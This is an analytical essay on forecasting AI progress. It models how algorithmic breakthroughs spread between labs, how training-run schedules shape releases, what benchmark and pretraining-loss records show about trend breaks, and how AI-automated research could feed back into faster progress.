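How often a lab has a breakthrough to itself depends on how long rivals take to catch up, relative to the time between its breakthroughs. Lab A makes one every four years on average, so if rivals catch up in seven months, it has no exclusive breakthrough 86% of the time. When it does have one, its methods are typically two or three times as efficient as its rivals', and occasionally far more. If breakthroughs were ten times as frequent and a tenth the size, lab A's average advantage would be the same, but it would have a slight lead 77% of the time instead of a larger one 14% of the time. Having twice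 as much training compute as a rival gives a lab a constant twofold advantage, which may be why compute explains so much of the difference between the best models.

Secrecy also slows the leading lab, which has to wait for other labs' discoveries. If all labs start with the same methods and share everything at once, lab A crosses the five-order threshold after 5.9 years with average luck. A seven-month delay in sharing adds about one month to that time, and a two-year delay adds three and a half months. If labs never learn from each other, lab A needs about a year longer.

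Rediscovery limits how long a secret can last. If a rival would take a year on average to find the same method by itself, a secret that would otherwise last two years gives an average lead of only about ten months over that rival.

Rankings of released models give some idea of how long leads last. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year from March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. These figures don't measure how fast labs copy one another, because a rival can take the lead with its own discovery or a larger training run, and the leader may have better models that it hasn't released.

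Models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese, lag further behind. Epoch AI estimates that their lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap may grow to nine months as access to chips and to other models' answers tightens. These figures are rough guides to d at best, because they include the effect of having less compute and leave out the time a method is kept secret before its release.

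Faster diffusion could also change how hard labs try. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In his baseline scenario, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. A common rule chosen in their joint interest would stretch this to 69 months. If every lab published its findings at once, they would slow to the same pace without a rule, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its research added. These numbers depend on assumptions about the prize and the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers labs that instead keep new capabilities internal for a while. Longer secrecy makes breaking an agreement to slow down more tempting, because a lab can build a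 bigger lead before its rival can respond.

A simulation that shortens d but leaves R unchanged may therefore overestimate progress. It may also underestimate progress, because when labs share methods sooner, others can build on them sooner and waste less effort rediscovering them.

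## How a discovery is used to train the most capable agent

In the basic model, effective compute rises on the day of a discovery, as if the lab immediately trained a new system with all its compute. In practice, this training takes months. Forecasters usually care most about agents, AI systems that work towards a goal over many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors.

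### The discoverer and the leader

Even if labs could use every discovery at once, the lab that makes a breakthrough often wouldn't have the best agent. That depends on effective compute, A × C. Suppose a small lab has a fifth of the leader's compute and finds a threefold speed-up:

| Stage | Small lab's A × C | Leader's A × C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Only the small lab has the method | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
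| Both labs have the method | 3 | 15 | 0.2 |

The small lab needs a speed-up above 5 to take the lead. With the sizes in the worked example, only about a quarter of its breakthroughs would be that large. If the speed-up grows with compute, the leader also gains more from the method than the small lab that discovered it. With the transformer's slope, a method that gives the small lab a speed-up of 3 gives the leader a speed-up of about 5. Once both labs have the method, the small lab's ratio falls to 0.12, leaving it further behind than before the discovery.

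C is the compute used in one training run. It is usually much less than a lab could get from all its chips, because the lab also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. If the leader devotes only a tenth of its chips to its largest run, a lab with a fifth as many chips can match that run by devoting half of its own chips to a single run.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of cheaper training, whether the savings come from algorithms or hardware. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance, which helps the richest developers too. They reach new abilities first,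 and have usually developed more advanced ones by the time others can afford the same abilities.

Other developers can take a long time to match the first. If algorithms improve threefold a year and everyone's compute stays the same, a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level after about 18 months. One with a thousandth of it needs more than six years. But Pilz and colleagues note that algorithmic gains usually come as separate innovations instead of a smooth trend. A single fivefold speed-up that everyone can use would immediately bring the developer with a fifth of the compute to the level the leader had before it, though it would also raise the leader's effective compute fivefold. Fast diffusion is worrying if the ability is dangerous. Epoch AI describes a case in which novices can afford to train a model that helps them make bioweapons soon after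 the leading labs first have one.

The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the best developers had little room to improve and others could catch up. But in direct competition, such as financial trading, a slight lead can still be worth a lot.

Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same methods and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. They acknowledge that the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and may keep some methods secret, which widens the gap between them and other developers. Publishing a model's parameters closes this gap immediately for that model. A simulation can drop the first two assumptions by giving each lab its own A and C.

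### From a small test to a release

Researchers usually try a new idea on a small model first. If it helps, they test it on larger ones, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Epoch AI notes that multi-query attention is one such method.

Two tests give only a rough estimate of how a speed-up grows with compute. Suppose a method gives a factor of 1.1 at 10²² operations and 1.5 at 10²³. If the trend continues, the speed-up at 10²⁶ will be 3.8. Errors of 5% in the two measurements, in opposite directions, would change this prediction to 2.7 or 5.4. A third test at 10²⁴ would narrow the range and use only 1% as much compute as the full run.

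If the method passes these tests, the lab uses it in its next large pretraining run, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. In post-training, the lab teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. It then tests the model for safety before releasing it.

For illustration, suppose that testing an idea takes two months, a new pretraining run starts every six months, each run lasts three months, and post-training and safety tests take another two. A tested method waits three months on average for the next run, so the average time from discovery to release is

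2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10 months

The delay ranges from 7 to 13 months, depending on when the next run starts.

Whether the forecast needs a correction for this delay depends on how the forecaster measures E(0), today's effective compute. If E(0) describes the latest released agent, the forecast needs no correction, because discoveries from the past ten months will appear in the coming releases, just as today's discoveries will appear in later ones. If E(0) instead describes what a lab could train with the chips and tested methods it has today, the forecaster should add the eight months it takes to wait for a training run to start, train the agent and release it. The expected wait in the worked example then rises from 6.1 to 6.8 years.

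### Why periodic runs both bunch and smooth progress

To include periodic runs in the simulation, the modeller gives each lab a schedule of start dates. If lab i starts its run at time s, its next agent has

log E = log A_i(s) + log C_i(s)

where A_i(s) includes only the methods that the lab has tested by then. The lab's effective compute stays at this level from the release until its next agent comes out. The best agent at any time is the released one with the highest E, whichever lab trained it.

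Discoveries made months apart can reach users on the same day if they go into the same training run. If a lab averages two usable breakthroughs a year and starts a run every six months, each run has a 37% chance of including no new breakthrough, a 37% chance of including one and a 26% chance of including at least two. Outsiders see no change for six months, then a jump that may combine several advances.

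The same schedule can make progress look smoother from one release to the next. In the worked example, compute doubles between runs, so even an agent with no new breakthrough is better than the last. If most advances are small, each run also includes many of them, and good and bad luck largely cancel out. Having several labs on different schedules also shortens the time between releases. Four labs on evenly staggered six-month cycles would release a new agent about every six weeks, although not all of these would be the best so far.

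Periodic runs add little uncertainty to a long-range forecast. A wait of zero to six months has a standard deviation of 1.7 months, compared with 1.3 years for the arrival date in the worked example. Periodic runs matter more to someone inferring the current pace of research from the last two or three releases.

### How long a run should last

A longer run uses more compute, but the lab has to settle on its methods earlier. If usable breakthroughs arrive at rate λ, the chance that at least one arrives during a run of m years, too late for the lab to use it, is

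1 − e^(−λm)

| Length of run | 2 breakthroughs a year | 4 breakthroughs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15% | 28% |
| 3 months | 39% | 63% |
| 6 months | 63% | 86% |
| 12 months | 86% | 98% |

A new breakthrough doesn't make the run worthless, since the lab still gets a better agent than it had before. To find the best length, suppose the lab wants the most capable agent it can have by a fixed date. A run of m years gets compute in proportion to m, but uses the chips and methods that were available m years before the date. If these together improve effective compute by μ orders of magnitude a year, then

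log E = constant + log m − μ × m

This is highest when m = 0.43/μ. In the worked example μ is 0.85, so the best run length is about six months. If breakthroughs arrived twice as often, μ would be 1.1 and the best run length would fall to less than five months. The shorter run would use 23% less compute, but this is a one-time loss, and the faster discoveries would make up for it in under six months.

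The exact length of the training run isn't critical. A run half as long as the best one gives only 18% less effective compute and frees the chips sooner, while a run twice as long gives 26% less.

Ryan Greenblatt makes the same argument without the formula in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). The training compute of leading models had been growing 4.5-fold a year, partly because training runs were getting longer. He doubted that runs would keep getting longer and thought they might even get shorter, because algorithms had started to improve faster, especially for reasoning models. Partly for this reason, he guessed that compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year from then on, or possibly much more slowly. In the worked example, changing the growth rate from 4.5-fold to 3.5-fold delays the smooth forecast by about nine months. A forecaster who raises λ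 but extends the old compute trend would therefore expect advanced AI somewhat too soon.

Greenblatt also mentions that reinforcement learning on longer tasks may be an exception and need longer runs, because each update to the model has to wait until the AI finishes its attempts. He didn't expect this to matter in the short term.

A lab could also stop a run and start again with the new method. If the run is a fraction x complete, restarting reaches the planned result sooner when

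S > 1/(1 − x)

Restarting a training run halfway through saves time only if the new method's speed-up exceeds 2, as it does for 55% of breakthroughs in the worked example. Three-quarters of the way through, the speed-up has to exceed 4, which is true of only 30%. The lab also has to test the method before using it, and if that takes two months, a method discovered halfway through a three-month run won't be ready before the run ends. Restarting makes sense mainly for long runs, or for a method that the lab had nearly finished testing when the run began.

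### Improving a model that already exists

A new network design or optimizer usually requires a new pretraining run, but a lab can apply a better reinforcement-learning method to a model it already has. In the example, such a method needs two months of testing, then two months of post-training and safety tests, so it reaches users after four months instead of ten. Improvements to scaffolding, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its work, can take effect within weeks.

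Redwood Research draws a different distinction, between advances that improve text prediction and advances that mainly improve useful work. The two distinctions don't match exactly. For example, training a model to predict several words at once, as DeepSeek-V3 does, may make it more useful without improving its next-word prediction, but the lab still has to pretrain a new model. In May 2025, Greenblatt estimated that algorithms had recently improved about 4.5-fold a year on useful tasks, compared with a measured trend of 3-fold a year for text prediction. He thought scaffolding had so far contributed very little to general software engineering.

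If research shifts from pretraining to post-training, progress speeds up temporarily even if the discovery rate λ stays the same. Suppose every breakthrough used to wait 10 months, and now half wait only 4. The average delay falls to 7 months, so during the shift labs release some new discoveries alongside older ones that were still waiting for a pretraining run. A forecaster who mistakes this for a permanent rise in λ will predict dates that are too early.

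### The path to reasoning models

OpenAI took about ten months to go from its 2023 prototype to the first version of o1. It trained o1 by applying reinforcement learning to its existing model GPT-4o, according to Redwood Research. The next version, o3, used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Greenblatt thinks o3's underlying model was probably GPT-4.1, which wasn't much better than GPT-4o, so he attributes most of the improvement to more, and possibly better, reinforcement learning.

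Labs can scale up a new kind of training very quickly if it starts small. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. A second tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and a third multiplies it by 5.5, which would take more than a year at the worked example's rate of compute growth. A breakthrough can therefore produce rapid progress until the new training makes up a large share of the total. After that, the new training can grow only as fast as compute does.

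Greenblatt guessed that reinforcement learning for o3 took about as much compute as pretraining GPT-4, and that companies already had enough chips for about 30 times more. At that point, he thought, the main limit was the number of useful environments, which are tasks with a way to score the AI's attempts. Companies were quickly adding more, but he didn't know whether people or AI were building most of them. Handmade environments would slow the spread of a discovery, because a rival that learned the idea would still lack the thousands of tasks.

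This also makes it hard to say how much of the improvement from o1 to o3 was algorithmic. Greenblatt would count code that generates environments as algorithmic progress, but he thinks large amounts of human labour spent building environments are more like a capital investment. In the breakthrough model, the original idea raises A and the extra training raises C. Handmade environments don't fit either term well, because they don't multiply the effect of all a lab's compute.

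Reasoning models also need more compute when people use them, so a lab might have enough chips to train an excellent agent but not enough to run it for many customers.

### How quickly a first version improves

The path to o1 is relevant to a disagreement about what would happen if AI still lacks a required insight and a lab finds it. Tyre, in *Eli's shortform feed*, thinks the first version of the missing technique may not work very well. But if it does something impressive that earlier models couldn't, the lab will be tempted to use it to train a bigger model or to train for longer. Because the new model would also have all the strengths of existing ones, he thinks the world could go from useful but limited tools to superintelligence within hours or days.

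A commenter replied, much as a critic of Byrnes did, that the technique would more likely improve gradually, as reasoning models had. Labs also test new methods on small models and start large runs only periodically. This smooths progress in some ways, though the commenter accepted that it can make progress jumpier in others.

The commenter gave about a 10% chance that a large algorithmic breakthrough, made over about a month, would take AI from well below very powerful to very powerful. With much less confidence, the commenter gave about a 40% chance that very powerful AI would arrive while a paradigm shift less than a year old was making progress substantially faster, perhaps only briefly.

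How long the change takes depends mostly on how many rounds of training the method needs. Suppose the first version needs three more rounds to reach its full effect. With the times used above, three rounds of pretraining and post-training take 15 months, while three rounds of post-training alone take 6 months. The change could happen within days only if the first version needed almost no further training, or one short run on chips the lab already had. The 10% estimate therefore seems reasonable, or perhaps too high, for methods that need a new pretraining run, but it may be too low for methods that a lab can add to an existing model. Tyre's examples, which include a clever agent scaffold and learning from experience, could be methods that a lab can add this way.

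The history of reasoning models supports the commenter more than Tyre, because even a method that worked on an existing model took about ten months to go from prototype to release. But some of that time may have gone into building environments and testing safety. A lab whose AI could generate its own training tasks might move faster, especially if it used the new agent internally before releasing it.

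A simulation can represent gradual improvement by adding each breakthrough's log S in parts over several releases. If a tenfold breakthrough is split equally across three successive releases, each gains a factor of about 2.2 from it. In the worked example, compute growth alone doubles effective compute between releases, so the breakthrough would appear as about a year of unusually fast progress instead of a single jump.

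## Whether the record of frontier models shows jumps

A year of unusually fast progress could be the result of a large breakthrough that labs adopt over several releases. It could also mean that a lab bought far more chips, or that researchers started to find small improvements more often. The cause matters for a forecast because some kinds of fast progress last longer than others:

| Cause | What should happen next |
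|---|---|
| One large breakthrough | Scores jump, then rise at the old rate from a higher level |
| More frequent small advances | Scores keep rising at the faster rate |
| A burst of compute | Scores rise quickly until compute growth returns to normal |
| A new use for compute | Scores rise quickly until the new use takes up much of the budget |

The most useful graph would plot ability against training compute, because extra compute moves a lab along its existing curve, while a better algorithm shifts the curve. But companies rarely publish the compute used to train their best models, so most analysts plot scores against release dates, where gains from compute and gains from better algorithms look the same.

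### Few models and noisy scores

Suppose one explanation predicts a single jump of 5 points on a test, and another predicts a trend that becomes 8 points a year steeper. Their predictions differ by less than 3 points from about 3 months to about 12 months after the change.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into a single number. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the margin of error for one recent model at roughly three points. Older scores are less certain. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a 90% interval 9 points wide, which is about a year and a half of progress at the pace of that time.

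Time horizons are even noisier. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, double the estimate for the leading model two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, which made its upper limit difficult to estimate. If horizons double every 3.5 months, as *METR Time Horizons* reports they have recently, that interval covers 13 months of progress.

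The scales are also partly arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and places other models relative to them. Smoothly stretching the upper end of such a scale would turn a straight line into an upward curve. This would change how large a jump looks next to ordinary progress, though it wouldn't create one. Time-horizon results depend on the success rate the analyst chooses. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the horizons for 50% and 80% success used to rise together but have recently diverged.

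The conclusion can also depend on whether unreleased models are included. Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos, which is a larger model, and no other change in the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the internal models in METR's study of the company rule this out and point to a steeper trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the same data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well.

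### Epoch's test of eight curves

A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises this objection to claims of a trend break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses it by testing each curve's predictions. Epoch fitted each curve to the models released up to some date and measured its error over the next six months, then added the next model and repeated the test.

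Epoch compared eight curves: a straight line, two separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line with at most one bend, and five curves that steepen continuously. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch tried them on four measures of ability:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Acceleration |
| METR time horizon, on a log scale | Acceleration |
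| Index of mathematics tests | Acceleration |
| WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks | No acceleration |

Across the first three measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

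WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that labs haven't focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on messier work may be slower. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks in OpenAI's own research that take about 16 minutes, while the task length estimated from the capabilities index would be 33 times as long.

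Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 points a year for other models. This is largely a comparison of two periods, because Epoch counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. Anything else that changed around then, such as spending or training data, would look like an effect of reasoning.

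The date of the change is uncertain as well. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. It estimated that progress on time horizons sped up by 40% in October. The April date may be early because labs were already using reinforcement learning in models that didn't reason at length, or the data may be too sparse to date the change to within six months.

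Epoch's test doesn't directly compare the breakthrough model with a smooth trend, because none of the eight curves is a staircase with steps of random size, but its data allow a rough check. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record on the index rose 36 points in 17 steps. The largest step accounted for 18% of the rise, and the two largest together for 35%. If all the steps came from one exponential distribution, these shares would average 20% and 35%, so the steps show no sign of a heavy tail.

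The two largest steps came one after the other, when OpenAI released o1-mini and then o1. If the steps came in random order, this would happen 12% of the time. After that, progress was steady. None of the 13 reasoning models that set a record was more than 2.2 points, or about eight weeks of progress, from Epoch's trend line. The steps also include measurement error and growth in compute, so they don't reflect breakthroughs alone.

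### One breakthrough or many

When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, Epoch's two trend lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extending the older line to June 2026 gives a gap of about 18 points, or three years. The initial jump accounts for only a quarter of that gap, and the steeper trend for the rest. A breakthrough with a fixed speed-up would have produced the jump without making the trend steeper.

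A speed-up that grows with compute would make the trend steeper, but probably not by this much. In the worked example, effective compute grows by 0.85 orders of magnitude a year. If that corresponds to 6 points on the index, the extra 8 points a year correspond to about 1.1 orders of magnitude. Training compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so the slope s would have to be 1.9 to produce the extra gain, nearly six times the transformer's slope.

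It seems more likely that labs had found a new use for compute in reinforcement learning. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the compute used for reinforcement learning had almost caught up with that used for pretraining in Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5. If the acceleration then stopped, it would permanently move the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Those two models came out in the summer of 2025, and the highest score on Epoch's index rose another 12 points in the following ten months, about as fast as before. Either reinforcement learning had more room to grow than this estimate implied, or other improvements kept progress going at that pace.

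Reasoning models can also get better results by thinking for longer, which makes each use cost more. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this explains little of the recent improvement. A commenter proposes checking whether the cost of running the models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does. If so, part of the progress comes from increases in spending that labs can't sustain.

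The trend also looks different for each lab. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist writes that the acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025. Each lab's trend became about twice as steep once, so nostalgebraist suspects that both breaks reflect the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, at different times. If so, a forecaster who counts every break as a new breakthrough would count this one twice.

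There are other explanations for the later break. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing research, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Anthropic is rumoured to have reimplemented OpenAI's idea within about two weeks, which would make a delay of a year or more surprising. If nostalgebraist is right, scaling up the method took far longer than copying it.

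Reasoning models fit the breakthrough model best if we treat them as one discovery that made many later gains possible. The first idea can count as a dated event, but most of the benefit came from the compute, training tasks and refinements that labs added afterwards.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures a model before any reinforcement learning. For each token in a text that the model hasn't seen, the tester takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

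loss = average of −log p

OpenAI published this average, also called log-perplexity, in November 2026 for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. Loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. In 2026 it fell below 0.8, and a model with a loss of about 0.76, a typical probability of 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones.

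Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models in the record, leaving out an unreleased one that also appears on the graph. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is 7.1 times as steep as the first.

This doesn't mean that effective compute is growing seven times faster than it should. In the scaling curve for transformers described earlier, each tenfold increase in compute removes 19% of the loss above the irreducible floor. The growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude a year is then

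growth = (fall in loss per year) / (0.205 × (loss − floor))

OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its code. At a loss of 0.9, three possible values give:

| Assumed floor | Growth before February 2026 | Growth after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.9 |

These figures are rough, because the scaling curve comes from small models trained on other text. But in every row, growth before 2026 is far below the worked example's 0.85, while growth since then ranges from normal to a little over twice normal. The long stagnation is at least as unusual as the fast progress that followed.

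OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. That supports gw's account of a two-year backlog of research. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, enough time for another very large training run. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

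OpenAI also attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment and only a smaller part of it to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. If a backlog was the main cause, progress should slow once OpenAI has used it up, but two straight lines fitted to 13 models can't show whether it will.

### Problems with the loss record

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised the concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI measures loss on code, and developers have trained recent models with more focus on code, so these models could have improved more on this test than in general.

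Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this artefact. He measured the loss of 19 open models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and the three results correlated strongly. Microsoft has also reported that its own base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result rules out the artefact, because Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models and Microsoft may have focused on code too.

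A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the record. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o. If it splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the loss of an equally good model rises from 0.91 to 0.96. This rise could hide real progress after GPT-4, but the new tokenizer can't explain the fall in 2026 unless it was changed again. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company might train for something other than predicting the next token, which would make its loss hard to compare with earlier models' losses.

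The largest gap in the record is post-training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimated that among open reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. He isn't sure this holds for the leading companies.

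The two records therefore show breaks at different times. Epoch's index sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly moving. Loss began to fall quickly in February 2026, but the best score on the index rose only 6 points between then and mid-August, a rate of about 12 a year. Some of OpenAI's best pretrained models came out later, so the index may still speed up. For now, a forecaster who used either measure alone to find breakthroughs would get the wrong dates.

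### Which versions of the model fit

A single release with a tenfold speed-up should have raised Epoch's index by 7 to 16 points, depending on whether the old or the new trend is used to convert speed-ups into points. The largest step since GPT-4, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini, was 6.6 points. That corresponds to a 2.5-fold to 9-fold speed-up, part of which came from growth in compute.

The record shows no tenfold jump in about three and a half years, so such jumps can't have been arriving much more often than once a year. A forecast that relies on them coming that often doesn't fit the record. But in the worked example, breakthroughs of at least tenfold arrive only 0.07 times a year, which gives a 79% chance of seeing none in this period. The record is therefore almost no evidence for or against rare, very large breakthroughs.

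A single smooth trend fits poorly, at least in mathematics and programming. The basic model, in which each discovery raises effective compute once and by a fixed amount, also does badly with both reasoning models and OpenAI's loss. Two changes would help. The simulation can hold discoveries back until a lab trains a new model, which would reproduce a backlog like OpenAI's. It can also let an occasional breakthrough raise the growth rate for some years as well as the level. If such a breakthrough arrives at time u, its contribution at time t is

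log S + Δ × (t − u)

until the extra growth ends. Here Δ is the extra growth in orders of magnitude a year. For reasoning models, the earlier conversion gives an initial speed-up of about 4.6 and a Δ of about 1.1.

The forecast then depends heavily on how long the extra growth lasts. With average luck and no extra growth, the worked example takes 5.9 years to cross its five-order threshold. A further year of growth at reasoning models' Δ reduces this to 4.6 years, and growth that continues until the threshold reduces it to 2.6 years. On Epoch's index, the faster trend lasted at least 21 months, from September 2024 to June 2026, and the record contains no earlier case to show when such growth ends.

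## What happens when the trained agents do the research

In the model so far, breakthroughs lead to better agents, but the agents don't help find the next breakthrough. If they do, the model has a feedback loop. A breakthrough lets a lab train a better agent, which adds research effort and raises the arrival rate of breakthroughs. But each breakthrough also makes the next one harder to find, which lowers the arrival rate, so the loop can speed up or slow down.

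### Waits that shrink and waits that grow

Suppose each breakthrough multiplies λ by a factor m, starting from the worked example's 0.5 a year. The expected waits are then 2 years, 2/m years, 2/m² years and so on:

| Breakthrough | Wait if m = 1.5 (years) | Total (years) | Wait if m = 0.8 (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2nd | 1.33 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
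| 3rd | 0.89 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| 5th | 0.40 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| 10th | 0.05 | 5.9 | 14.9 | 66.5 |

With m = 1.5, the total never exceeds

2 + 1.33 + 0.89 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/1.5) = 6 years

Infinitely many breakthroughs cannot happen in six years, so something the equation leaves out, such as a limit on how good algorithms can get, must end the acceleration before then.

The actual waits are random, and their total has a standard deviation of 2.7 years. The first wait accounts for more than half of the variance, so luck matters most at the start, before anyone would notice an acceleration. The sizes of breakthroughs also matter, because a large one should raise the rate more than a small one. If sizes vary as in the worked example, and 1.5 is the effect of an average breakthrough, the expected total rises from 6 to 6.9 years, because a few small breakthroughs in a row can keep the rate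 low for a long time.

The factor m depends on the arrival-rate equation, λ = θ × R^p × A^(−β), and on how research effort combines labour with experimental compute, R = L^α × X^(1−α). Suppose agents do all the research, their labour grows in proportion to A, and the lab gets no more chips. A breakthrough with speed-up S then multiplies the rate by

m = S^(pα − β)

An average breakthrough in the worked example has a speed-up of about 3.2. If pα is 0.6 and β is 0.25, m is 1.5. If pα is 0.4 and β is 0.6, m is 0.8. The waits shrink when

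r = pα / β > 1

A smooth model has the same condition, because the growth rate of A rises with A when r is above 1. The earlier example of research effort had p = 0.5 and β = 0.6, which gives an r of at most 0.83, even if experimental compute doesn't matter. With r below 1, progress would jump when agents took over the research and then gradually slow down.

### Training time and experiments

A breakthrough can't add research effort until the lab has trained an agent with it. In the earlier example, this training took four months for a method that a lab can apply to an existing model. If the search for each breakthrough had to wait for the latest agent, the tenth breakthrough in the m = 1.5 case would arrive after 8.9 years instead of 5.9. The wait between breakthroughs would never fall below four months, so the lab could make no more than about three a year.

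Existing agents can keep searching for breakthroughs while the lab trains their successor, and one training run can incorporate several breakthroughs. Training time therefore limits the number of generations of agents more strictly than it limits the number of breakthroughs. Labs could also use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

Experiments also limit how fast the agents can make breakthroughs. Suppose the tests behind one breakthrough occupy all of a lab's experimental chips for three months. The lab then can't make more than four breakthroughs a year, however many ideas its agents have. With four times as many chips, the tests would take about three weeks. But if training runs had also grown fourfold and the tests had to grow with them, the tests would still take three months.

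The formula for R has no such floor, and nobody knows how far extra labour can replace chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%. That suggests chips aren't a hard limit today. But if agents did 900 times as much work on the same chips, each agent would have far less than a tenth of the compute a researcher has now.

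### How strong the feedback might be

Davidson and Houlden simulate a lab whose AI does all of its research while its compute stays fixed. At the start, the lab can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Three uncertain numbers largely determine what happens next:

| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial increase in the pace of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
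| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limit of software efficiency | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | about 10 |

"Software" here includes data and scaffolding as well as algorithms. For the initial increase, Davidson and Houlden relied partly on a survey of only five researchers, whose guesses for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. They estimated r from the past growth of research effort and software efficiency, then adjusted it for compute bottlenecks and for AI getting smarter. Their estimate of the distance to the limit is the most speculative of the three. They think training could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before it matches human learning, and the rest of the estimate is largely a guess about how far AI could improve on that.

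In their simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. They find about a 60% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes at least ten. These are years of total progress at recent rates. They attribute half of that to software, so three years of total progress require six years' worth of software progress.

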